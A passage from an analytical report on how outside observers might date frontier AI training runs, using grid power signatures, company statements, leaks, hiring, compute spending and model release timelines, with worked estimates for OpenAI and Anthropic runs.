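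Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before it samples them. An unfiltered meter records any cadence above 1 Hz as a slower one, which the tracker can still find. A meter that filters out fast changes would remove that signal, and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. The faster rate is also better for telling jobs apart, because at two readings a second a job at 1.2 Hz looks the same as one at 0.8 Hz.

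Grid operators already have instruments that are fast enough. The synchrophasor units that Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe report 30 or 60 times a second, though not every data centre has one at its connection to the grid. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that sensors beside the chips give much finer detail, but using those sensors requires access to the hardware.

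### From detecting training to dating it

To date a run, an inspector would apply the test to successive five-minute windows. A run that starts partway through a window may not fill enough of it to exceed the threshold, so the start lies either in the first window that tests positive or in the one before. This places it within ten minutes. Similarly, the end lies either in the last window that tests positive or in the one after. For a three-month run, a ten-minute error makes no practical difference to the compute estimate.

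A single positive window is not reliable enough to show that training has started. A day has 288 windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms daily at a site that does no large-scale training. If the inspector accepts a start only after three positives in a row, and errors are independent, the chance of three false ones is one in a million at any given point, or about 3% over 90 days. The inspector can still date the start to the first of the three, so the rule does not make the date less precise.

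Missed windows limit how short a pause the meter can identify. At a detection rate of 96%, a 90-day run would have about 1,000 missed windows, and once or twice three in a row would look like a 15-minute pause. An hour-long gap would almost never arise by chance. The meter could therefore date any pause long enough to be worth subtracting from the calendar span, but it would overlook most of the brief interruptions that Meta counted in the Llama run. These figures would be worse if errors came in clusters, as they might if faulty equipment produced a misleading signal for hours.

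The same windows give an estimate of active training time that allows for both kinds of error:

share of time spent training = (share of positive windows − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a test with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is positive for 80% of windows over 100 days, the site trained for about 83 of those days.

No published study appears to have tested whether a site's power draw can be used to date a whole training run. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows of a full day into one verdict on whether the site trained at all, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, but that verdict does not show when training started.

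The nearest work is by Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, who look for moments when data centres at different points on the grid swing together because they share a training job. From one reading a second at each of three substations, they calculate what share of the total variation a single common pattern can explain. The share is about a third if the sites vary independently and close to one if they move as a unit. They then keep a running total:

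new total = max(0, old total + share − usual share − allowance)

Small, random increases disappear because the allowance pulls the total back to zero. A lasting increase accumulates until the total crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm. The episode counts as over when the total returns to zero. This kind of test suits dating because it is designed to find when something changed. However, the episodes lasted only 10 to 30 seconds and came from a simulated grid. An inspector could feed the tracker's scores into a similar running total to find the start of a run that lasts for months, but somebody would have to show that this works.

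### What a change of cadence means

A meter that tracks the cadence might also show when one job replaces another. The cadence depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each step, how the developer divides the work among the chips, and the hardware. A new job will often differ in at least one of these. If a site's cadence holds near 0.9 Hz for two months, disappears for a day and returns at 0.6 Hz, it is reasonable to guess that a new run has started.

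It is only a guess, because the same model can continue at a new cadence. Meta doubled the amount of data in each step partway through the Llama run. On a fixed number of chips, that would roughly halve the cadence without a new run starting. If the number of chips doubled at the same time, the cadence would stay roughly the same, and the meter would show only a rise in power. Moving to newer chips or training on longer texts could also change the cadence.

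Different models can have the same cadence, as Meta's abandoned run 11 and the released OPT-175B may well have done. Even unrelated jobs can have matching cadences by chance. If two cadences fall at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, they will be less than one of the tracker's frequency steps apart about one time in eight.

An inspector should therefore read the cadence together with the level of power, and even then most changes have more than one explanation:

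| Change in the record | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The rhythm appears | A run starts | A run arrives from another site, or other work with a regular cycle starts |
| The cadence jumps | A new job starts | The same run continues with new settings, or a different job becomes the strongest |
| The rhythm stops and power falls to the idle level | The run ends | The run pauses, or the developer is repairing a fault |
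| The rhythm stops but power stays high | Other work replaces the run | The same model moves to a stage of training with a weaker rhythm |
| Power from the grid drops almost to zero | The site switches to backup power | The whole site shuts down |

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Ko and Zhu could not check their training model against a large site, because companies keep their power records private. The serving model has less support, since nobody has compared it with measured loads. This matters a lot for the false-alarm rate, which depends on what a site's power draw looks like when no large run is present. The simulated training also omits the checkpoints and restarts that interrupt a real run. A half-minute checkpoint takes up a tenth of a five-minute window, so it would probably lower the score without hiding the run, but this is untested.

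Better data would help. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements of training and serving on a supercomputer at five and ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. But the measurements cover individual jobs, and the dataset's whole-site profiles come from a model. Measuring a single chip is not enough, because the rhythm is weak when a chip works alone and never has to wait for others. On one A100, it amounted to only about 0.4% of the chip's power.

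Another weakness is that the tracker begins its search at 0.3 Hz, while the average cadence of the Llama run is less than 0.2 Hz. The tracker might still notice such a run, because a cycle that switches between high and low power also contains faster components. By a formula from Krajacic and colleagues, the component at twice the cadence is half as strong as the main one if power is high for two-thirds of each cycle. For the Llama run, that component would appear at a little under 0.4 Hz. Extending the search to lower frequencies would be more dependable, but it requires longer frames and makes rapid drift harder to follow.

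### Other sources of rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle and a stream of user requests that arrived at fixed intervals. Three classifiers that combined several features of the power trace labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as real work that an observer could mistake for training from power draw alone. Serving a model can also produce a regular cycle, for instance when a developer runs it over a large archive in equal batches.

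Equipment can produce its own rhythm in the power draw. On the A100, the circuit that manages the chip's power caused a variation at 0.31–0.45 Hz. Dominion's 0.40 Hz swings fall within that range, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the circuits on different chips are not synchronised and their variations largely cancel across a site. Other equipment can affect a whole site at once. Dominion also recorded an oscillation at more than 14 Hz that lasted two hours, which the data centre's owner traced to its backup power units. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the known signals at each facility, as gravitational-wave observatories do, so that inspectors can discount them, though compiling the list would require access to the site.

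### Batteries, shared sites and reinforcement learning

The power swings that help an inspector recognise training also disturb the grid, and operators are trying to get rid of them. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports that NERC issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads in May 2026, partly because of oscillations. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, now limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts per site. A 500-megawatt site whose power dipped by 30% in every training step would have to reduce its swings roughly tenfold.

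Developers can smooth their power draw with batteries that charge when the chips' demand falls and discharge when it rises. Jensen and colleagues built a system that turns a sudden 80% drop at the rack into a gradual decline over tens of seconds. If the grid supply follows the chips' demand with a lag of about ten seconds, a swing that repeats every second shrinks to roughly a sixtieth of its size. A stop of several hours still shows in full. An observer may therefore be able to tell when a smoothed site's load rose or fell, but no longer whether the load was training. Checkpoint dips may also disappear if developers fill them with serving work to keep the power steady, as Ma and colleagues propose.

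The tracker can still work when the power draw is smoothed. It scores the rhythm relative to other variation in the same frequency range, so equipment that shrinks all of it equally has little effect until the signal is lost in the meter's own noise. In the simulations, halving the signal near the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, while removing 90% or more of it at 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered the rate to between 45% and 63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely, which would leave no rhythm to detect. They recommend placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the inspector needs access to the racks.

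An operator who wants to escape detection can weaken the signal, but in small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective ways of doing so made training much less efficient.

The tracker can also miss the end of a run when several large jobs share one meter. In the simulations, one job used 90% of the peak power, whereas a site such as Colossus 2 has three companies as users. The tracker follows only one rhythm, which will tend to be the strongest. If the largest run stops while another continues, the tracker may switch to the second and keep reporting training without a break. The end of the first run would then appear only as a jump in cadence, if at all. Separate meters for each hall would help, as long as each job stayed in its own hall.

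Reinforcement learning probably has a weaker rhythm than pretraining. The model spends much of its time generating answers, which resembles serving, and answers of different lengths finish at different times. Parameter updates come in between, and some developers overlap them with the generation of new answers. None of the simulations covers this kind of training. An observer with a meter might therefore be able to date the end of pretraining well but see little of what followed, even if the developer went on training the same model on the same chips for weeks.

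## Company statements, leaks, hiring and spending

People inside a company know a training run's dates, which outsiders can only estimate from power use, and they sometimes disclose them. An executive may announce that training has begun, an employee may talk to a reporter, or a stock market filing may show what the company paid for computing. Unlike power data, such evidence can identify the model and the stage of training. But the people who disclose it choose their words, and they usually have some purpose other than helping outsiders date a run.

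### Reading a statement about training

Statements about past events are the most useful. If a company truthfully announces that training has begun, the date of the announcement is the latest possible start. If it announces that pretraining is complete, that date is the latest possible end. A forecast sets no limit at all. A denial sets an earliest possible start, but only for the model that the speaker had in mind. OpenAI's public statements about its large models since 2023 include several kinds:

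| Statement | What follows if it is true | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate on 16 May 2023 that the company was not training "what will be GPT-5" | The run for GPT-5 began after that date | Whether other large runs were under way |
| OpenAI wrote on 28 May 2024 that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" | That run began by 28 May 2024 | How recently it began, and which product it would become |
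| Altman wrote on 12 February 2025 that OpenAI would next release "the model we called Orion internally" | Orion's pretraining had very probably ended | When it ended |
| OpenAI wrote on 22 July 2025 that it had begun "early training and inference workloads" on new machines in Texas | Some training had taken place there by that date | Whether it was a test, a small job or part of a large run |

Altman told the Senate under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so his denial deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because an open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman added that OpenAI had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months, but this did not mean that training would start as soon as the six months ended. An analyst who assumed that it would, and that training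 would take 120 days, would have expected it to run from 16 November 2023 to 15 March 2024. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

A company gains from seeming slow if it worries about regulation, and from seeming fast if it is competing for investors, customers or staff. Musk's claim that training at Colossus had started on 100,000 chips, when the known power supply could run about a third of them, fits the second case. Mikhail Parakhin, then a senior executive at Microsoft, had less to gain when he wrote in August 2024 that training a much larger model "takes at least 6 months". Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner, so he may well have known OpenAI's plans, but his remark was about such runs in general and gave no dates.

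### OpenAI's runs before GPT-5

The fullest account of how OpenAI spent the two years after GPT-4 comes from unnamed people close to the work. In *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, published in The Wall Street Journal, Seetharaman (2024) reported that OpenAI had done at least two large runs, each lasting months, while trying to build GPT-5.

In that account, OpenAI began a run called Arrakis in mid-2023, partly to test a new design. It went slowly, which suggested that a larger run would take an extremely long time and cost too much. In early 2024, researchers did several smaller runs to build confidence. By May they were ready for another large run, of a model called Orion, which they expected to last through November. After it started, they found that the training data was less varied than they had thought. OpenAI had already spent too much to start over,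 so the researchers looked for more data to add while training continued.

The May start is fairly secure because it agrees with OpenAI's statement of 28 May. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* also mentions at least two large runs, but its source is Seetharaman's article, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

If Orion's run started between 1 and 28 May 2024 and ended on 30 November as planned, it lasted 186 to 213 days. That is longer than any language-model run in Epoch AI's table of training times and about twice as long as the 89 to 104 days listed for the largest models. The plan may have included some post-training, and the actual end date is not public. Still, the report is a good reason to take seriously the upper end of the two-to-six-month range for a frontier run.

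Seetharaman described Orion as GPT-5, but Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's announcement that OpenAI would release it as GPT-4.5. A later article in Fortune (2025) shows that the company was selling access to the model by 27 February. Counting from 1 May, the run therefore lasted at most 302 days. Since Orion became a product, Arrakis is the only one of the two large runs that fits the description of a run that never did.

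Two well-sourced leaks about the same run can disagree by months about when it took place, as they do for OpenAI's Arrakis. Fortune (2023), relying on a report by the technology news site The Information, wrote that OpenAI had meant Arrakis to make ChatGPT cheaper to run and had scrapped it by mid-2023. According to Seetharaman, the run started in mid-2023. Both could be roughly right if OpenAI began in the spring and gave up within a few months, or if the name covered more than one project.

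Unreleased runs matter most to someone matching a model to activity at a site. Suppose an observer saw OpenAI's chips working steadily from July 2023 to the end of November 2024, and knew of only one large model that followed, GPT-4.5. If the observer attributed the whole period to that model, they would infer a run of 518 days, about two and a half times the length OpenAI reportedly planned. Seetharaman's remark that GPT-5 had been in the works for more than 18 months could lead to the same error, because it describes a project that included several runs and the time between them.

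### Anthropic's postponed run

Companies seldom announce the dates of a run before it begins, but Anthropic has done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for laws to slow the development of the most capable models and describes steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic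 would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

If this is true, pretraining of the next model had not begun by 30 November, the day of the announcement, and will not begin before 1 January 2027. Anthropic has given no exact date for the original or new start. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original date must have been between 20 and 30 November for the new one to fall in January, and the new date is between 1 and 11 January. If pretraining starts in January and lasts two to six months, it will end between the beginning of March and the end of July. Extending the delay would make these dates later.

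In the post's title, StanislavKrym calls the six-week delay a pause, which could mislead an analyst. Anthropic postponed a run that had not started, so the delay is not part of the run's calendar span or its active training time. Subtracting six weeks from the length of the later run would make the compute estimate too low.

Much of Anthropic's other work continues during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The commitment covers only the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic can still post-train models it has already pretrained. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so release dates are a worse guide than usual to when the company finished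 training.

Another of the measures could help date the end of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. If an outsider learned that such use had begun on 1 June, training must have ended by 18 May, provided that Anthropic keeps to the rule and counts the 14 days from the last training step. That would be a tighter limit than the release date.

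### Whether the gap would have happened anyway

A user called Archimedes commented on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models, and may have planned to spend the next weeks on post-training them anyway. This is plausible, since the company's newest models came out on 9 November. If so, Anthropic's announcement would have presented an ordinary gap between large training runs as a sacrifice.

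Other commenters replied that an employee would expose a fake delay, and that Anthropic was also making sacrifices such as moving researchers to safety work. The first reply is persuasive against an outright lie, such as secretly pretraining the model in December, but less so against Archimedes's suggestion, which doesn't require anyone to have lied. A company can plan for November, expect to miss that date, and then announce a delay for safety reasons. Few employees would see enough of the schedule to object.

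The more the delay sets the company back, the stronger the announcement is as evidence of a sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If a company can recover most of the lost time, it has less reason to avoid the delay, and the announcement is weaker evidence. ABC News reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but does not suggest that the essay was the reason.

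A power meter could disprove the claim that pretraining had not started, but it could not show whether Anthropic would otherwise have started it. The meter would show busy chips without the rhythm of a large pretraining run whether the company had postponed a run that was ready or was between runs.

The best evidence would be records from before the decision. If Anthropic had finished its trial runs, fixed the model's design and reserved chips for late November, the delay was real. If it had scheduled the same chips for post-training until January, Archimedes is right. It would also help to know how long the company's earlier gaps between pretraining runs lasted, because a two-month gap means little if the previous ones were just as long. If Anthropic extended the delay past January and gave a security reason, an ordinary gap would be less likely.

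Outsiders have none of these records, but some people with access might. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent but have roughly the access of an employee. METR had already seen internal data and interviewed staff to assess how fast Anthropic's research was moving. An evaluator who saw the October schedule could answer the question in an afternoon, if Anthropic allowed them to publish the answer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something like this almost three months before Amodei's announcement. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

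### Hiring and staff moves

Job adverts are public and dated. A large run needs people to prepare it and deal with its failures, so an observer might expect a burst of adverts for training engineers shortly before one starts.

Job adverts for training engineers are hard to use for dating a run because of the delay between an advert and useful work. If a company advertises in January, takes three months to choose someone and wait out their notice, and needs two more to train them, the new engineer contributes from June. The run could begin before then with existing staff, or much later. Companies also advertise to replace people who leave, to staff a new data centre or to collect applications for the future. A leading developer is nearly always preparing, running or finishing some kind of training, so its need for training engineers is fairly constant.

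How much an observer can learn from a job advert depends on how often similar ones appear when no run is coming. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company advertises for training engineers in 60% of the months just before a large run and in 50% of other months. An observer who initially put the chance of a coming run at 50% should raise it to only about 55% after seeing such an advert. Measuring the real percentages would require a set of runs with known dates, and the companies whose runs matter most publish the fewest dates. Without that comparison, an observer should hardly change their estimate because of an advert.

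Adverts for on-call engineers, who fix faults at night and at weekends, are less specific to training runs than they look. OPT-175B needed many manual restarts, which gave its developers good reason to keep someone on call, but software has since taken over much of this work, as it did in the Llama 3.1 405B run. Services that answer users' requests also need on-call engineers, and those services run continuously. The rota for a particular run would be much better evidence, since it should begin and end at about the same time as the run. It is an internal document, so an inspector could ask to see it but the public could not.

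Staff sometimes reveal dates when they change jobs. An engineer who worked at OpenAI from October 2024 to April 2025 wrote after leaving that the job had included helping to train GPT-5 "and future models". If so, some work on GPT-5 took place in those seven months. That work may have been the main run, preparation or post-training, so the remark doesn't show when the run started or ended. Remarks from several people with different employment dates and roles could narrow the period, but an analyst would have to check that they all meant the same stage.

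Staff moves within a company reflect changes in its training plans sooner than hiring does. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in the preceding months. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Rojas notes that the affected teams include pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). A company about to launch its largest run would probably not give up senior pretraining staff, so the moves support the claim that no launch was imminent.

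The staff moves don't resolve Archimedes's objection, because the end of a run is also when a company can most easily spare pretraining staff. The report of the moves comes from the same essay as the report of the delay, so it is not independent confirmation. The moves would be more useful evidence if outsiders could also see staff returning. If many of the pretraining staff went back to their old teams in late December, an observer would have a reason to expect a January start.

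### Closing a product to free computing capacity

A company short of chips may take them from one of its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI would shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for other priorities, including a new model codenamed "Spud".

Altman had reportedly told employees that Spud's pretraining was already finished, so anyone who took the closure as a sign that the training run was about to start would have dated the start of pretraining after its end. A model at that stage still needs chips for post-training and testing, and then a great many to serve users. The freed capacity could have gone to any of these, or to the other priorities.

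The date the chips were reassigned is also uncertain, because a company may announce a closure weeks before it takes effect and wind down the service gradually. The chips may also have been unsuitable for a large run. Serving videos needs only small groups of chips, which may sit in different data centres, while pretraining usually needs a large cluster. An outsider could conclude only that OpenAI valued the chips more for other work than for Sora. It might have done so because it was training heavily, but also because it expected many new users or wanted to end an expensive product.

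### Why a computing bill does not reveal a run

Training costs a great deal of money, so a large run might be expected to stand out in a company's accounts. In practice most of the research bill pays for other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs, meaning the runs that produced released models:

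| Company | Research computing bill over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models the companies never released. A run like Arrakis therefore counts as research here, however large it was. Large runs are not necessarily rare, even though those that led to a product made up a small share of the spending.

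For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the bills come from the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the compute of each released model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range for it, and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Across these ranges, the estimated cost of the same run varies by a factor of 4.7, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to see how much the result varied. For reinforcement learning, they give utilisation as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, and using the lower range roughly triples the estimated cost of the same training.

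The shares are therefore rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the total spending still includes the research behind those models.

A share of spending also differs from a share of computing. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If OpenAI achieved 30% utilisation in final runs and 15% in everything else, the final runs' 9.6% share of spending would have paid for about 18% of the operations.

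Denain and Wu's method cannot date a run, because it assumes the timing. They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. An error in this delay makes only a modest difference over a whole year, but it can make a large one for a single model. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so a one-quarter delay would place its costs in the last three months of 2024, but its run had reportedly begun in May 2024.

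Quarterly bills would not show when a run started, paused or ended, because a company usually pays for its chips whether or not a large run is using them. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 90-day quarter costs $432 million whether it uses them for one run or for thousands of experiments. The bill rises only if the company adds chips, which it may do for research or to serve users. If the company owns its chips, its accounts spread their cost over several years, which hides a run's timing even more.

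Knowing the exact cost of a run is not enough to work out its length. Seetharaman writes that a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that buys between 167 million and 333 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 to 76,000 chips for six months, or twice as many for three months.

The published figures are coarser than quarterly bills. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives one total for research computing at each of three companies, covering a full year for Anthropic, nine months for MiniMax and six months for Z.ai. Anthropic's figure of $4.1 billion for 2025 comes from a press report that the company spent this much on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all its research computing. The periods are also doubtful, because Epoch AI gives MiniMax's spending as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while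 Denain and Wu give $141 million for those months and the previous quarter. The two figures can hardly both be right unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in the extra quarter.

A sharp rise in spending doesn't necessarily mean that a large run has started. Z.ai's bill was $183 million in the first half of 2025, out of $216 million for the year to June. If both numbers are correct, its spending grew more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, but Denain and Wu estimate that only about an eighth of the year's bill paid for final runs.

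A company's computing bill can, however, be used to calculate a maximum length for a run. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so its bill covers everything it used. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, $141 million buys 94 million GPU-hours. A run on 20,000 chips could have lasted at most 196 days in the period the bill covers, even if MiniMax had done no other research. The same calculation would not give a maximum for Z.ai, because it also owns and leases some equipment, and the published figure excludes the cost of that equipment.

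## What a released model reveals about when it was trained

A model's release date is usually the best-documented date connected with its training, and training must have ended by then. Pretraining may have ended months earlier, because other work can come between the last pretraining step and the launch. Outsiders can sometimes narrow the range by studying the model itself. Training can't have ended before the most recent events covered in the model's training data. Signs that the model shares a base model with an older release suggest that pretraining ended before that release, which may have been a year or more earlier.

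One launch can have several dates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released that model to a limited set of organisations first and to all paying users over the following days. A documented use of a model before its launch is more helpful than any of these dates for working out when pretraining ended, because pretraining has normally finished by the time a model does useful work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that an internal version of that model helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics. If OpenAI published the date of that work, outsiders would have a tighter limit on the end of pretraining than the launch date provides.

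### Known delays between training and release

Few developers have published both dates. The table lists the delays that are at least partly known.

| Model | Milestone in training | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Pretraining ended on 6 January 2022 | May 2022 | About four months |
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| Grok 3 | Pretraining ended in early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 45 days |
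| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining had ended by 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 30 days or more |

GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022, according to its system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that developers often publish at launch. The phrase probably referred to pretraining, because OpenAI kept testing and improving the model for more than half a year afterward. An analyst who knew when the run of 90 to 100 days began, but treated the release as its end, would have concluded that it lasted about ten months.

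Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview unusually gives the date on which the company's own staff began to use the model, 24 February. Because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment, the first such review it had done, before letting staff use an early version widely. Pretraining had very probably ended by then. Post-training may have continued, because Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and nearly all the tests in the system card concern a later, final snapshot. The latest date for the end of training as a whole is 7 April.

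Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave it only to partners who would use it for cyber defence. An analyst who counted only general releases would have found no limit on when this model was trained.

### What fills the delay

Part of the delay is still training, since post-training can take days or months.

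Testing before release adds more time. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that some Nvidia employees tested it for several weeks. Governments increasingly take part as well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations. Riley's (2026) *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* reported on 25 June that OpenAI was releasing its next model in stages so that the government could vet it.

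A company may also time a launch for commercial effect. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI hurried, waited or happened to be ready. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that at least one major developer had released a new version of a coding model in each week of the preceding three months, so almost any launch would have fallen close to a rival's.

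Because these activities overlap, adding up their lengths would overstate the delay. Suppose post-training takes 45 days, outside testing takes 30, of which 20 fall within post-training, and the company then waits 10 days for a good moment to release the model. The delay is 65 days, although the three figures add up to 85. A government review may cause no delay if it happens during post-training, but it delays the release by its full length if it starts when the model is finished.

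### GPT-5.5 and "Spud"

GPT-5.5 shows how an assumed delay can mislead even a careful analyst. On 24 March 2026, The Information reported in an exclusive, *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, that Altman had said Spud's pretraining was finished. The Decoder's summary doesn't say when it finished. Altman also expected OpenAI to have a "very strong model" within "a few weeks".

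OpenAI released GPT-5.5 thirty days later. The analyst Vladimir Nesov judged it unlikely to be Spud, because if Spud had only recently finished pretraining, a month left very little time for post-training and safety tests. The price also suggested a different model. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 and far less than Claude Mythos, at $25 and $125. Larger models cost more to run, so GPT-5.5 looked about the size of Opus, and Spud might have been a larger model that OpenAI was still preparing. Nesov allowed that GPT-5.5 might still be Spud if pretraining had ended earlier than the report implied.

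Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud. Kantrowitz (2026) spoke to him shortly after the release and uses both names for the model in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*.

The Information's report was always compatible with this, because pretraining could have ended weeks or months before Altman mentioned it, though "finished" was easy to read as "just finished". His forecast of a strong model within a few weeks also fitted the release of GPT-5.5 well. Nesov had given more weight to his own assumption about how long post-training and testing take than to a fairly direct hint from the company's chief executive.

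Testers' accounts make it even less plausible that pretraining finished in late March. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote on 24 April that they had been trying GPT-5.5 for "the past few weeks". If that means three weeks, outsiders had a working version by about 3 April, ten days after the 24 March report. Either OpenAI did most of the post-training extraordinarily fast, or pretraining had ended well before that report.

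The confirmation also led Nesov to reinterpret an earlier remark. On 11 March, Altman had said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would become the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. Nesov now concluded that the site had been doing reinforcement learning on Spud, whose pretraining was already over, although the remark had naturally read as a reference to pretraining. Kan and colleagues support Nesov's reading. They write that OpenAI and Nvidia chose their words precisely when they described the model as "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, and that the chips were used only for post-training, never at that scale. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 was "trained with" GB200 and GB300 systems, which could refer to pretraining or post-training.

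If Nesov's revised view is right, pretraining ended before 11 March, at least 43 days before the release. An analyst who assumed the activity at Abilene was pretraining would have dated its end too late. They might also have used the wrong chips in the compute formula, since OpenAI may have pretrained Spud on older hardware at another site.

The original error came from treating a typical delay between the end of pretraining and release as a minimum, when past delays vary too much for that. Subtracting GPT-4's delay from GPT-5.5's release date would place the end of pretraining between 10 September and 10 October 2025, while subtracting Grok 3's would place it on 9 March 2026. These dates span six months, longer than most pretraining runs. Delays may also shrink as companies get better at post-training, for instance by having a new model learn from an older one that has already been through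 it. An analyst can use past delays to judge which dates are more likely, but needs a dated statement or a dated use of the model to rule any out.

### What a knowledge cutoff limits

A model's release date is the latest that its training could have ended, and its knowledge cutoff can give the earliest. The cutoff is the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. If a model reliably knows about an unpredictable event, some of its training must have happened after that event. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is 1 December 2025. If OpenAI added the newest data during pretraining, pretraining ended in the 113 days between that date and The Information's report on 24 March.

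A model's data cutoff does not show when its training run started. Developers can collect the data long before they use it. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, according to its system card. If the run took 90 to 100 days and finished in August 2022, it began between late April and early June, seven or eight months after the cutoff. Other developers add fresh data during a run, so the run may begin before the cutoff.

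Developers can also add new data after the main pretraining run ends. Many now include a stage called mid-training, in which the base model trains further on selected material before post-training begins. Microsoft AI (2026) reports using this stage to put more weight on science, mathematics and programming in MAI-Thinking-1, after which the model could handle texts of up to 256,000 tokens. A developer can also add recent news at this stage, which moves the cutoff without a new pretraining run.

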